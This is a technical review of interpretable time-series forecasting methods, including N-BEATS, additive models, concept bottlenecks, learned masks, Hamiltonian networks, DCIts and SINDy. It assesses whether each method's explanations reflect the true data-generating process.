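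The division between the two curves isn't unique either. Both formulas include a constant, so adding 10 to the trend and subtracting 10 from the seasonal curve leaves the forecast unchanged. For monthly series the overlap is much larger. The horizon is 18 months and i runs from 0 to 8, so the seasonal blocks have 17 independent curves for a forecast of 18 values. They can reproduce almost any forecast, and miss less than 1 per cent of the variance of a straight line. The order of the blocks and the course of training, rather than the form of the seasonal blocks, keep the trend out of the seasonal curve.

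The blocks use waves with periods of 18, 9 and 6 months and shorter, but none with a period of 12 months. They can still combine these waves into a yearly pattern, but someone who read the individual coefficients as cycles in the data might report an 18-month cycle that doesn't exist.

Oreshkin and colleagues reasonably claim only that practitioners can use the curves like those of a traditional decomposition. The curves describe the forecast but don't show how it depends on the data. *Towards Transparent Time Series Forecasting* (Kacprzyk, Liu and van der Schaar, 2024) calls a model transparent if people can understand how changing an input would change the prediction. N-BEATS doesn't meet this definition, because it uses an ordinary network to compute the coefficients from the past values.

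### Additive models

A generalised additive model shows the effect of each input as a separate curve:

g(y) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The function g rescales the output, for example from a probability to log odds. Plotting f₁ shows the effect of x₁. Kacprzyk and colleagues point out that such models predict a single number and don't directly apply to a whole forecast curve, but they can forecast one step ahead if the inputs are past values.

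*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several algorithms for fitting these curves on ten classification datasets. The four best were within 0.2 percentage points of each other in average accuracy (area under the ROC curve), but they often gave different explanations. On records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, one algorithm showed no effect of race on the risk of reoffending, while another showed a strong effect. The second algorithm also showed the risk rising steeply with length of stay, while a third showed no effect of length of stay.

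Some of these differences come from sparsity. Explainable Boosting Machines build each input's curve from many small decision trees. The standard version adds trees for each input in turn, while a sparse version always adds the next tree for whichever input reduces the error most. The sparse version showed little or no effect of race or sex, probably because it attributed their effects to inputs correlated with them.

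Its loss was only 0.5 per cent higher across all defendants, but 6.5 per cent higher for Asian defendants. That group had only 31 people, so the figure is uncertain, although removing race from the standard version raised the group's loss by a similar amount. A sparse forecaster could similarly omit a cause and attribute its effect to a neighbouring lag or a correlated series.

Smoothness can also hide patterns. In intensive-care records, a measure of how well patients absorb oxygen was often missing for healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The true curve for the risk of death therefore drops sharply at 332. Tree-based models found the drop. Splines, which join smooth curves together, missed it and underestimated the risk over a wide range around it. The drop comes from the hospital's record-keeping rather than from physiology, but record-keeping is part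 of the process that generated the data.

Chang and colleagues tested the algorithms against a known truth by keeping the real inputs and generating new outcomes from five kinds of fitted additive models. Each algorithm tended to recover the curves best when the data came from a model of its own kind. Tree-based models also produced sudden jumps in the effect of blood pressure when the true curve was smooth.

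Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models overall, partly because splines most often predicted accurately while producing inaccurate curves. That advice suits data with sudden jumps. Splines may work better when the process is smooth, particularly when data are scarce, and the study did not test the small datasets common in research on splines. Features that recur across several kinds of additive model deserve more trust, as do those that recur across fits to separate samples.

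### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck, like the one in ConceptTS, explains a forecast through its named units. In *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024) built one into the Autoformer, a transformer for long forecasts. Their two concepts were the hour of the day and the forecast of a simple linear autoregression fitted to the same data.

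They trained the network with the loss

(1 − α) · forecast error + α · (1 − average similarity)

with α = 0.3. The similarity is between each part of the bottleneck and its concept. They measured it with centred kernel alignment, which works out how similar each pair of examples is according to the network and according to the concept, then compares the two patterns on a scale from 0 to 1. This is directly optimised interpretability.

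van Sprang and colleagues also removed the connection that normally carries information around the layer, and in some versions added a free component with no assigned concept. On six datasets, forecast accuracy was mostly unaffected. When the timing of the data shifted, they corrected the model by editing the bottleneck instead of retraining it. That is good evidence that the model uses this part of the network in roughly the way its label suggests.

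A unit can still carry information beyond its label. Van Sprang and colleagues describe this problem, known as information leakage, in earlier concept bottlenecks. If a unit for "overheating" can take any value between 0 and 1, the network may use 0.81 and 0.82 to encode different information about something else. Joint training on the concepts and the forecast encourages this whenever the extra information improves the forecast. A free component can help because it can carry the extra information instead.

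High similarity doesn't rule out leakage. If part of the bottleneck represents a concept perfectly but also contains an unrelated signal a tenth as large, the similarity measured by linear centred kernel alignment falls only from 1 to 0.99995. The next layer can multiply the extra signal by ten and use it in full. The Autoformer's decoder, which computes the final forecast, also receives recent values directly, so some information bypasses the bottleneck.

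Even without leakage, the designer has chosen the concepts. If a forecaster relies on an hour-of-day unit, this shows only that the hour helps predict the series. The real cause might be the daily temperature cycle.

Time adds another requirement. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a concept has to keep its meaning as the model moves forward in time. They give the example of an engineer who monitors a machine's temperature. Overheating describes the present moment, while thermal stress builds up over time and the engineer may want to forecast it. A unit that matches thermal stress now is not enough. After the model's own update, the unit must match the thermal stress at the next step:

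P( Z(t+1) = C(t+1) | data up to t ) = 1

Here Z is the model's variable and C is the concept. De Felice and colleagues warn that without this condition the match could decay exponentially. For example, a unit with a 95 per cent chance of staying correct at each step has only a 36 per cent chance of staying correct for 20 steps. They also require the rules connecting the concepts to satisfy constraints the user accepts, such as that more heat never reduces stress.

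This is a strong objection to concept models that match labels only at the present moment, because someone who wants the dynamics needs the update rule as well as the variables. De Felice and colleagues also object to relying on interpretability that arises as a by-product of training. Other researchers have found human concepts inside trained networks, but De Felice and colleagues call such matches "incidental rather than structural". Their own definition, however, compares a model with an expert's concepts and constraints, so even a perfectly aligned model will be wrong if the expert is wrong about the machine.

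### Learned masks

Some forecasters explain their forecasts by selecting inputs. One network, the selector, takes in the whole window and picks out a few values. Another, the predictor, makes the forecast from those values, so they appear to be all the evidence the forecast uses.

But the selector can pass on information through which input it selects. Suppose it works out from the whole window whether a series will rise or fall, then selects lag 1 for a rise and lag 2 for a fall. The predictor needs only to check which lag it has received and can ignore the value. A user would see accurate forecasts, each with one selected input, and would wrongly conclude that lags 1 and 2 drive the series.

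Jethani and colleagues showed in 2021 that when a selector and a predictor are trained together, the selector can learn to encode the prediction in its choice of inputs. To address this, they trained the predictor on randomly chosen inputs, so that it couldn't learn to associate a particular choice with a particular prediction.

IB-Forecast, by Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, trains the two parts together but limits what each can do:

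1. It subtracts each series' average over the window, divides by its standard deviation and removes a learned daily or weekly pattern.
2. It cuts what remains into patches of 12 time steps, and a transformer opens or closes a gate for each patch.
3. It sets the closed patches to zero and forecasts from the open ones.
4. It adds back the repeating pattern and restores the average and scale.

The loss combines the forecast error with terms that keep most gates closed, hold the share of open gates near a chosen level and discourage scattered selections. The model's squared error averaged 0.344 over five datasets, compared with 0.343 for the best opaque model. On a dataset with 862 road-traffic series, its error was 9 per cent higher than that opaque model's.

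Zheng and colleagues tested the explanations by measuring how much the forecast changed when they removed the selected inputs, and how much it changed when they kept only those inputs. They divided each change by the change from removing all inputs, then subtracted the second result from the first. An explanation that selects exactly the inputs the model uses should score about 1. The table gives results for two sets of readings from an electricity transformer and one from a weather station, with 14 to 20 per cent of IB-Forecast's gates open.

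| Explanation | Transformer, hourly | Transformer, every 15 minutes | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's own gates | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Removing one patch of IB-Forecast's input at a time | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Weights of DLinear, a linear forecaster | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Attention in the Temporal Fusion Transformer | −1.48 | −0.35 | 0.42 |

These scores measure how faithfully an explanation describes the model, not the process that generated the data. A mask that selects every input gets a perfect score of 1 without explaining anything. The scores also favor models that use few inputs. DLinear's weights describe its calculation exactly, but it scored only 0.39 on the hourly data because it draws on the whole input window.

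Zheng and colleagues guarantee that, once the average, scale and repeating pattern are known, the forecast depends only on the gates and the contents of the open patches. But the forecast can still depend on closed patches through the gates, because the transformer computes the gates from all the patches. For example, it could open patch A only when patch B is positive, so the forecast would depend on B even if B's gate never opens.

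The test results suggest that this happens to some extent. If the gates had stayed the same, keeping only the open patches would have left the forecast unchanged, but it changed by a relative 0.07 to 0.13.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the explanations matched the process that generated the data. They simulated four series in which a short bump in the past sometimes caused a response in the future. In a harder version, they added a decoy, a weaker and noisier copy of the bump that helped predict the response but didn't cause it. They scored each explanation by the chance that it ranked a true cause above another randomly chosen input, so guessing would give 0.5.

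IB-Forecast scored 0.91 without the decoy and 0.88 with it. PatchDecomp, which writes each forecast as a sum of contributions from patches, fell from 0.90 to 0.82. Yet without the decoy, PatchDecomp's forecast error was only about half of IB-Forecast's. A good forecaster may use the decoy partly because two noisy readings of the same signal are better than one. Training for prediction alone can therefore favour an explanation that includes a false cause.

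The result most relevant to Barić and Horvatić's claim comes from changing the weight on the loss term that keeps gates closed. With a weight of 0.02, the score with the decoy was between 0.09 and 0.36, which means the model relied more on the decoy than on the true cause. With a weight of 0.1, the score was between 0.85 and 0.88. Most comparisons of forecasters are less controlled than this one, which kept the architecture and the process the same. The stronger explanation term therefore made the explanation more accurate.

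This is only one simulation, and Zheng and colleagues designed it to match their model's structure. When they removed the repeating pattern from the model, the score without the decoy fell from 0.88 to 0.63. The gates also selected many inputs around each true cause, so they are better at showing roughly where a cause lies than exactly which values matter.

### Energy functions in Hamiltonian networks

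Some designers take the structure from physics. A Hamiltonian network learns one function H(q, p) of a system's positions q and momenta p, and computes the motion from its derivatives:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

These equations keep H constant along every trajectory, whatever function the network learns. Users can read H as the system's energy and plot the paths along which it stays the same. When the system conserves energy, the assumption that H is constant is correct and prevents long forecasts from slowly gaining or losing energy.

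Friction breaks the assumption. Take a mass of 1 on a spring, with a friction force of 0.2 times its velocity:

dq/dt = p

dp/dt = −q − 0.2p

Suppose the training data contain the correct rates of change for states spread evenly in all directions around the resting point. The Hamiltonian model with the lowest squared error then has H = ½p² + ½q² + 0.1qp, which gives

dq/dt = p + 0.1q

dp/dt = −q − 0.1p

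This model accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance in the rates of change and has the correct frequency. But its oscillation never dies down, while the true one loses half its amplitude in about 1.1 cycles. Its equations are also misleading, because they contain half the real friction and a term, 0.1q, that makes the position drive its own growth. Its energy function includes an interaction between position and momentum that the true system doesn't have.

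Gruver and colleagues found in 2022 that Hamiltonian networks forecast well mainly because they model acceleration directly and avoid complexity that the choice of coordinates would otherwise introduce. The networks' assumptions of energy conservation and symplectic structure, a related geometric property, mattered less. When the researchers relaxed these other assumptions, their models did as well as Hamiltonian networks or better on systems that conserve energy, and much better on systems that don't.

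For the mass on a spring, this means building in only dq/dt = p and letting a flexible network learn dp/dt, so the network can represent the friction correctly. Accurate forecasts from a Hamiltonian network are weak evidence that a system conserves energy, because the accuracy may come from a part of the design that would work just as well with friction.

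## Reading interaction coefficients from a forecaster: the DCIts experiments

The Hamiltonian network misrepresented friction because its form could not represent it. DCIts has a less restrictive form. It forecasts with a weighted sum of past values, and the weights, called transition coefficients, can change with every forecast. Its designers claim that training for prediction gives truer explanations. Barić and Horvatić tested whether the model's transition coefficients match the ones that generated the data.

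### From the input window to the forecast

Two networks process the window of past values in turn. The Focuser gives each past value a number between 0 and 1, which acts as a mask. The model multiplies the window by the mask and passes the result to the Modeler, which gives each past value a number of any size and either sign. The product of the two numbers is the transition coefficient:

α = F · C

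forecast = Σ α · (past value)

Here F comes from the Focuser and C from the Modeler, and the sum runs over every series and lag in the window.

In both networks, filters of seven shapes scan the window, some covering one series over all lags and others covering all series at a single time. Three further layers combine the results. The networks differ only in the last layer, which limits the output to the range from 0 to 1 in the Focuser but not in the Modeler.

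With two series and two lags, a forecast of series 1 might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Past value | Value | F | C | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series 1, one step back | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Series 1, two steps back | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Series 2, one step back | 3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Series 2, two steps back | −1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.27 | 0.27 |

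The contributions add up to a forecast of 1.06. Someone reading the coefficients would conclude that series 1 depends mostly on its own last value, and negatively on series 2 after a delay of two steps. For a simpler summary, Barić and Horvatić add up the absolute coefficients for each source, which gives 0.42 for series 1 and 0.28 for series 2, or 60 and 40 per cent of the influence. The forecast of series 2 uses four other coefficients.

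The mask is less informative on its own. If F were 0.4 and C were 1.0 in the first row, the coefficient would still be 0.40, so the forecast doesn't determine the individual values of F and C.

An extended version adds a constant to each forecast, along with terms for the square, cube and higher powers of each past value. Every power has its own Focuser and Modeler.

The training loss contains only forecast error, but Barić and Horvatić also considered the explanations when designing the model. They tried many combinations of filters and layers, five times each, and chose the architecture partly because its coefficients were stable.

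### Forecast errors and recovered coefficients

The DCIts experiments used eight simulated datasets of 20,000 time steps, adapted from the benchmark on which the researchers had earlier tested attention-based networks. The researchers compared DCIts with IMV-LSTM, the most reliable network in that benchmark. The table shows mean squared errors in thousandths.

| Dataset | Process | DCIts | IMV-LSTM |
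|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constants plus noise | 2.98 | 2.91 |
| 2 | Five separate series, lags 3 and 7 | 0.76 | 1.81 |
| 3 | Five separate series, nonlinear | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 4 | Two series driving each other | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 5 | One series driving itself and four others | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| 6 | The same, nonlinear | 1.27 | 1.43 |
| 7 | A mixture of links, some negative, with constants | 3.10 | 5.14 |
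| 8 | Links that switch on and off | 25.5 | 258 |

DCIts had the lower error on every dataset except the constants. It also gave much better explanations. Some of its coefficients were:

| Link | True value | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 2, lag 3 | 0.5 | 0.4992 |
| Dataset 2, lag 7 | 0.5 | 0.5010 |
| Dataset 4, series 2 to series 1, lags 2, 5 and 9 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.396, 0.197, 0.398 |
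| Dataset 5, series 1 to series 4, lags 3, 4 and 8 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.09, 0.07, 0.82 |
| Dataset 7, series 1 to series 2, lag 2 | −1 | −0.94 |
| Dataset 7, constant in series 2 | 1 | 0.89 |

The largest relative error was for one of the weak links in Dataset 5, whose coefficient the model underestimated by 30 per cent. The model still identified the correct lags.

In a separate test, each of three series depended on the last two values of all three. This is a vector autoregression (VAR), the standard linear model for several series. Its 18 coefficients ranged from 0.02 to 0.4, and DCIts matched all of them to two decimal places.

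Forecast error also showed how far back each process reached. When Barić and Horvatić varied the window from 3 to 12 steps, the error dropped sharply once the window reached the process's longest lag, which was 7 steps for Dataset 2, 9 for Dataset 4 and 5 for Dataset 7.

The most impressive result comes from a nonlinear process, in which the first series follows

x(t) = −2.75·x(t−3) + 3.75·x(t−3)³ + noise

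The second series follows the same rule with lag 5, and the third is an average of earlier values of the other two. Given linear, squared and cubic terms, DCIts recovered linear coefficients of −2.749 and −2.7501. It correctly found no squared terms, and no cubic term in the third series.

Because the coefficients can vary with the input, the model could have made identical forecasts without the cubic term by using a linear coefficient of −2.75 + 3.75·x(t−3)². Nothing in the loss favours the simpler version it learned, so this is good evidence that training on forecasts can lead to a readable equation. But the designers had supplied the right terms, and the result may depend on the architecture as much as on the loss.

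### Noise that makes recovery easier

For most of these results, Barić and Horvatić trained the model on the absolute error instead of the squared error. The absolute error worked better on Dataset 4, where the validation loss oscillated widely with the squared error.

This may be partly because they added noise to each series at only about 30 per cent of time steps, so the rule held exactly at the rest. Suppose a past value equals 1 on ten occasions and its true coefficient is 0.5. Seven of the next values are exactly 0.5, and noise moves the other three to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The coefficient that minimises squared error is the mean of these values, 0.53, while the one that minimises absolute error is their median, 0.5, which matches the true coefficient.

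This could also explain why the coefficients for Dataset 2 are so accurate. With 20,000 time steps, ordinary least squares would typically miss each of them by about 0.007, while DCIts missed by 0.001 or less. If so, the model would lose this advantage on a process disturbed at every step, as many real ones are. Barić and Horvatić varied how often the noise occurred in Dataset 2, from never to every step, and the forecast error stayed stable except at the highest frequencies. But a stable forecast error doesn't show that the coefficients stayed equally accurate.

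### A stable but false coefficient

To separate real links from noise, Barić and Horvatić train the model five times and keep only the coefficients whose average across the runs differs significantly from zero. On Dataset 7, with a window of seven steps, this filter correctly removed every coefficient beyond lag 5 in the forecasts of the first series.

All five runs use the same simulated series, so the filter detects errors that arise by chance in training but not errors caused by chance patterns in the series. Genkin and Engel's method, which compares fits to separate samples, would detect both. Neither method detects an error that recurs in every fit, as seems to have happened with Dataset 8.

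The first series in Dataset 8 switches between a low level of 0.2 and a high level of 0.7, and stays at each for about 50 steps on average. Its level five steps earlier determines what drives the second and third series. When that level is high, the second series is 0.8 times the first series five steps back. When it is low, the second series is two thirds of the fourth series two steps back. DCIts recovered these coefficients as 0.796 and 0.6663, and switched between them at the right times. It did equally well on the third series. This is an advance over IMV-LSTM, which had failed to separate the sources in an earlier version of this problem.

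But DCIts got the first series wrong. The true rule is a constant plus noise, and the constant changes from 0.2 to 0.7. DCIts estimated the constant as 0.196 at both levels. At the high level, it also gave the series' own last value a coefficient of 0.49, although the true coefficient is zero. The reported standard deviation of this coefficient was only 0.04, so a stability test would keep it.

One cause is the form of the model. In the standard design, the part that computes the constant receives a fixed input, so the constant can't respond to the data. Barić and Horvatić tried giving that part recent values instead, but the result didn't change.

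The training objective offers another explanation. The model never observes the current level, and the last value of the series is the best clue to it. A good forecaster should therefore use the last value, even though the generating rule doesn't. A constant of 0.196 plus 0.72 times a last value of 0.7 gives the correct forecast of 0.7, so forecast error can't distinguish this account from the true one. (With the reported 0.49, the forecast would be only 0.54. Either smaller coefficients supplied the rest, or the forecasts at the high level were too low.)

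Here, training for prediction clearly produced a false link. This happened on the dataset where DCIts had its largest forecasting advantage, with an error about a tenth of IMV-LSTM's.

### Products of different variables

DCIts has terms for powers of a single past value but none for the product of two different past values. Such products are common in nature. In the standard predator-prey model, for example, the number of prey eaten depends on the number of predators multiplied by the number of prey.

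DCIts might still forecast such a system well by letting the coefficient on the prey vary with the number of predators, or the coefficient on the predators vary with the number of prey. The forecasts would not show which version is right, and a reader would have to infer from the changing coefficients that the system depends on the product of the two populations.

Results from a similar model suggest that some information would remain. Marcinkevičs and Vogt simulated ten predator and ten prey species for 2,000 time steps and fitted their own network. The average of the share of real links it found and the share of absent links it left out was 0.96, and it nearly always found the right sign. Unlike DCIts, their network was helped by two penalties on its coefficients.

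### How far the results support the claim

The experiments show that a model trained only on forecast error can recover many true coefficients, but not that it recovers them better than a model trained with an explanation term, because Barić and Horvatić never trained DCIts with such a term. IMV-LSTM can't serve as that comparison, because it is also trained to forecast and has a different architecture.

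The model's form also gives it a large advantage. Five of the eight datasets come from constants or weighted sums with fixed coefficients, which DCIts can represent exactly. Dataset 8 has a similar form between switches, and the two nonlinear datasets pass a weighted sum through a smooth curve. DCIts therefore imposes a structure that closely fits most of its tests, although its designers criticise other methods for imposing too much structure. Its success on these tests is weak evidence that it would work on systems whose equations have another form.

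Finally, all the data were simulated. Barić and Horvatić acknowledge in the first version of the paper that real series have missing values and structural breaks, and that the model still needs to be validated on real data.

The 2026 revision answers some of these points by limiting its aims. It claims success only "within the controlled benchmark setting". The stated aim was to test whether a model can provide readable coefficients without losing much accuracy, not to rank forecasters. According to the revision, an ordinary VAR is preferable where a simple linear process describes the data well, because it is simpler and more efficient. The VAR test was meant only to check DCIts against a known answer before moving to harder problems.

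These limits are reasonable for a paper introducing a method, and the results meet that narrower aim, but the experiments don't test the broader claim about training objectives. The limits also make the switching and cubic processes the most important evidence, because an ordinary VAR could represent most of the other processes.

### Experiments that vary the penalty

Marcinkevičs and Vogt came closer to the missing comparison by training their model with different weights on its two penalties, including zero. On 500 time steps from Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere, the penalty on large coefficients was particularly important for finding the true links. On simulated brain recordings with only 200 time steps, both penalties helped considerably, which the researchers found unsurprising given how few observations and true links there were.

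Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality*, made a cleaner comparison with a general-purpose network. Such a network has no explicit coefficients, so they read its derivatives with respect to the past values, which in a linear model equal the transition coefficients. They trained the same network with and without a penalty on the squares of the derivatives:

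forecast error + λ · (sum of squared derivatives)

The table shows how well the derivatives ranked true links above false ones, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1. Each cell gives the score without the penalty, then with it.

| Simulated data | No extra layers | One extra layer | Five extra layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear process, 100 series | 0.67, 0.95 | 0.50, 0.89 | 0.61, 0.69 |
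| Brain recordings, 15 regions | 0.27, 0.75 | 0.18, 0.45 | 0.23, 0.33 |
| Lorenz-96, 10 variables | 0.57, 0.69 | 0.77, 0.96 | 0.96, 0.99 |

The penalty improved the score in all nine comparisons. It also raised a recurrent network's score on Lorenz-96 from 0.54 to 0.93. The penalty acts on the same derivatives that serve as the explanation, so these results count against the view that optimising an explanation directly makes it less true.

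However, the penalty also improved the forecasts. On Lorenz-96, it raised training error from 0.005 to 0.020 but lowered test error from 0.109 to 0.083. The unpenalised network had fitted noise, which is likely with series of 200 to 600 time steps. Zhou and colleagues think that good prediction and good causal constraints help each other. With 20,000 time steps, the network would overfit much less, so the penalty might make little difference.

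The penalty could even make the coefficients less accurate. Zhou and colleagues scored only the ranking of links, so their results don't show whether it distorts the size of the coefficients. Suppose an input has variance 1 and a true coefficient of 0.5. A penalty with λ = 0.1 lowers the optimal coefficient to 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45. If every input is affected equally, the ranking stays perfect but every coefficient is 9 per cent too small. On Dataset 2, DCIts without a penalty came much closer to the true coefficients than that.

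### The missing experiment

A direct test of the claim would train DCIts several times with the same data, architecture and starting weights, varying only the strength of an explanation term in the loss. Setting the strength to zero gives the existing model. The term could be one of the penalties that Marcinkevičs and Vogt used, or Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's penalty on the gap between coefficients and derivatives.

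The researcher should choose the weight by forecast error on held-out data. Marcinkevičs and Vogt tuned their models by comparing the results with the true links, which is a fair way to find each method's best performance but is impossible with real data.

The simulations should include short and long series, noise at every step, hidden levels like the one in Dataset 8, and products of different variables. Each case needs several independently generated samples, so that the results don't depend on a lucky one.

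Each model should then be scored on its forecast error on new data and on the average gap between its coefficients and the true ones. Where the true coefficients aren't unique, as with products, the second score should compare the derivatives of the forecast with those of the generating rule. If the version without an explanation term has the smaller coefficient error even on short series, that supports the claim about training. If it does so only on long series, its advantage depends on having plenty of data.

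A separate experiment should test the effect of the model's form by training a free-form network, with as many parameters as DCIts, on forecast error alone and comparing the two models' derivatives. If DCIts came closer to the true derivatives for processes that are weighted sums but not for others, its success would be due more to the form its designers chose than to training for prediction.

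## Recovering an equation: direct fitting and extraction from a trained network

DCIts recovered a cubic equation after its designers supplied the cubic terms. A researcher who doesn't know which terms to supply can fit formulas directly to the data, either by choosing from a long list of terms or by searching over whole expressions. Or she can train a network to predict the data, then look for a formula that reproduces what part of the network computes. Extracting a formula this way also lets her compare the same network trained with and without an explanation term, a comparison the DCIts experiments did not include.

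### Choosing terms from a list

Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy) assumes that only a few terms govern a system. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced the method, and a journal published it in 2016. The basic version has five steps:

1. Measure every variable of the system at many times and estimate its rate of change at each.
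2. List candidate terms, such as 1, x, y, x², xy and sin x, and compute their values at the same times.
3. Use least squares to write each rate of change as a weighted sum of the candidates.
4. Delete every term whose coefficient is smaller than a chosen threshold, and refit the rest.
5. Repeat step 4 until no more terms drop out.

The best-known early result was the recovery of the Lorenz equations from simulated data:

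dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

If the list contains a constant, the three variables and their six squares and products, there are ten candidate terms for each of the three equations. SINDy has to find the seven of these 30 terms whose coefficients aren't zero. The Lorenz system is a favourable case because the researcher can measure all three variables, the list contains every true term, and chaos takes the system through enough different states to distinguish the terms.

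The threshold in step 4 needs care because the size of a coefficient depends on the units. Suppose a spring's equation of motion includes the term 10x³, with x in metres. If the researcher records x in centimetres instead, the coefficient becomes 0.001. A threshold of 0.01 would keep the term in metres but delete it in centimetres. Rescaling the variables to a similar size before fitting reduces this problem.

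### Noise in the measurements

Step 1 is the weak point when measurements are noisy. Suppose each measured position has a random error of about 0.01 and the instrument records a position every 0.01 time units. The usual velocity estimate divides the difference between the next and previous positions by 0.02, which gives an error of about 0.7. Sampling ten times as often raises the error to about 7, because the position changes less between samples while the noise stays the same.

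Weak-form versions of SINDy avoid differentiating the data. They multiply both sides of the equation by a smooth weight φ(t) that is zero at both ends of a time window, then integrate over the window. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the data to the weight:

∫ φ·(dx/dt) dt = −∫ (dφ/dt)·x dt

The researcher chose φ, so they know its derivative exactly, and the integral averages out much of the noise. With a window of one time unit and the weight sin²(πt), the error in the average rate of change is about 0.004. But the candidate terms are still calculated from noisy values. For example, the square of a noisy measurement is on average too large by the variance of the noise.

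Ensemble versions of SINDy fit many random resamples of the data and keep the terms that most of the fits select. Like Genkin and Engel's comparison of samples, this removes terms that fit chance features of a few observations but can't detect a mistake that every fit shares, such as a missing candidate term. *Integrating prior knowledge in equation discovery* (Gonzalez, 2026) lists about a dozen extensions of SINDy, many of which address noise or equations that the original form can't express.

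### A pendulum fitted with the wrong terms

A pendulum shows what happens when the list lacks the right term. In suitable units, its angle x obeys

d²x/dt² = −sin x

Suppose a researcher measures the acceleration without noise at angles spread evenly between −1 and 1 radian (about 57 degrees either way). Her list contains x, x² and x³ but no sine. Least squares gives

d²x/dt² = −0.998x + 0.158x³

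This equation is off by at most about 0.001 over the measured range. A reader would conclude from it that a spring pulls the pendulum back and weakens as it stretches.

Outside that range, the equation fails badly. At 3 radians, where the pendulum is nearly upright, sin x is 0.14 but the fitted expression gives −1.26, so the fitted pendulum accelerates strongly away from the bottom instead of gently back towards it. The fitted equation also puts the upper balance point at 144 degrees instead of 180. Past that point, its pendulum speeds up forever instead of swinging over the top as a real one does.

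With a threshold of 0.2, SINDy would delete the cubic term and refit the linear term to −0.904x, which describes an ordinary spring. Both equations are sparse, and the threshold determines which one SINDy returns for the same pendulum.

Refitting over a different range can expose the mistake. Measurements between −2 and 2 radians give −0.972x + 0.133x³, so the cubic coefficient shrinks by about 16 per cent. With noiseless data, the coefficients of a correct equation would stay the same.

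Adding sin x to the list solves the problem only if the data are very accurate. Between −1 and 1 radian, a combination of x and x³ is so close to sin x that the regression can hardly separate the three. With 1,000 observations and a noise level of 0.01, the standard error of the sine's coefficient is about 1, as large as the coefficient itself. The researcher needs data from larger swings or a theoretical reason to expect a sine.

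Barić and Horvatić worry about this kind of distortion. A free-form network wouldn't impose a cubic, but if it were trained on the same small swings, it would also have no information about what happens at 3 radians.

### Searching over whole formulas

Symbolic regression needs only a list of operations, such as addition, multiplication and sine, from which a program builds its own terms. Popular programs such as Eureqa and PySR use a search modelled on evolution. They keep a population of formulas, alter the better ones, and repeat. The search needs much more computation as formulas get longer, since ten symbols can form 10¹⁵ strings of length 15, before counting the possible values of the constants.

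The program usually returns the best formula it found at each level of complexity, and the user has to choose among them. A common rule favours the largest proportional drop in error per added symbol:

score = −(change in log error) / (change in complexity)

Suppose the formulas with five, nine and fifteen symbols have errors of 0.40, 0.020 and 0.018. Going from five to nine symbols scores 0.75, and going from nine to fifteen scores only 0.02, so the rule selects the nine-symbol formula. Like the penalties in AIC and BIC, the rule favors simpler formulas, which may or may not suit the process.

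An accurate formula can still have the wrong structure. Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data*, tested a network whose units compute functions such as squares, sines and products. They repeatedly removed its weakest connections and retrained it, producing a series of shorter and shorter formulas. On 31 known physics equations, every formula they selected explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in new data, but only 19 had the right structure.

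Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that PySR often recovers the exact structure of such textbook equations more reliably. But PySR gave inconsistent results on a problem with no known answer. The task was to find how the energy of the boundary between two copper crystals depends on the angle between them, using 96 simulated boundaries. Separate runs on the same data produced different combinations of square roots, logarithms and trigonometric functions, which explained between 60 and 93 per cent of the variance in held-out data. Their own network found another formula, which explained 79 per cent.

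One way to judge a term is to remove it from the learned formula without refitting and measure how much the error bound that covers 90 per cent of cases rises. For the equation f = β(1 + α cos θ), removing either true term raised the bound from 0.018 to at least 4.7, while removing small false terms lowered it. The test worked less well for E = μ(1 + χ)B. The learned formula contained both true terms, μB and μχB, but their coefficients were 0.79 and 1.33 instead of 1, and false terms compensated for the errors. Removing μB raised the bound about as much as removing either of two false terms did. The test therefore measures how much a formula's accuracy depends on a term, and the accuracy of a wrong formula can depend heavily on a false term.

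Researchers now also use language models to propose formulas in equation search. Textbook equations are a poor test of this approach because a model may simply reproduce them from its training data. Newly invented equations, or measurements from a system that nobody has yet described, make a fairer test.

### Formulas that forecast chaotic series

Most of this work measures success by how well a formula fits. In *Turning Time Series into Algebraic Equations*, Panja, Younes and Chakraborty (2026) tested how well such formulas forecast. They simulated 132 chaotic systems, trained models on 1,000 values of one variable from each, and predicted the next 200 values one step at a time. A forecaster based on PySR had the lowest typical error, ahead of N-BEATS, a transformer and several other standard methods. This held whether the models used the last 5, 10 or 25 values as input.

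So readable formulas need not forecast worse than opaque networks, at least one step ahead on noiseless series of this length. The result doesn't show that the formulas are true, because Panja and colleagues scored forecasts and did not check the formulas against the known equations. They also sampled each system 100 times per cycle, so a forecaster can do well just by continuing the latest trend:

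X(t) ≈ 2·X(t−1) − X(t−2)

For a sine wave sampled this finely, the rule's error never exceeds 0.4 per cent of the wave's height. The rule would predict almost any smooth series well, even though it contains nothing specific to the process.

The formulas for real data illustrate this. For weekly sea-surface temperatures in the part of the Pacific that scientists use to track El Niño, the PySR-based forecaster found

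X(t) = 0.985·X(t−1) + 0.417

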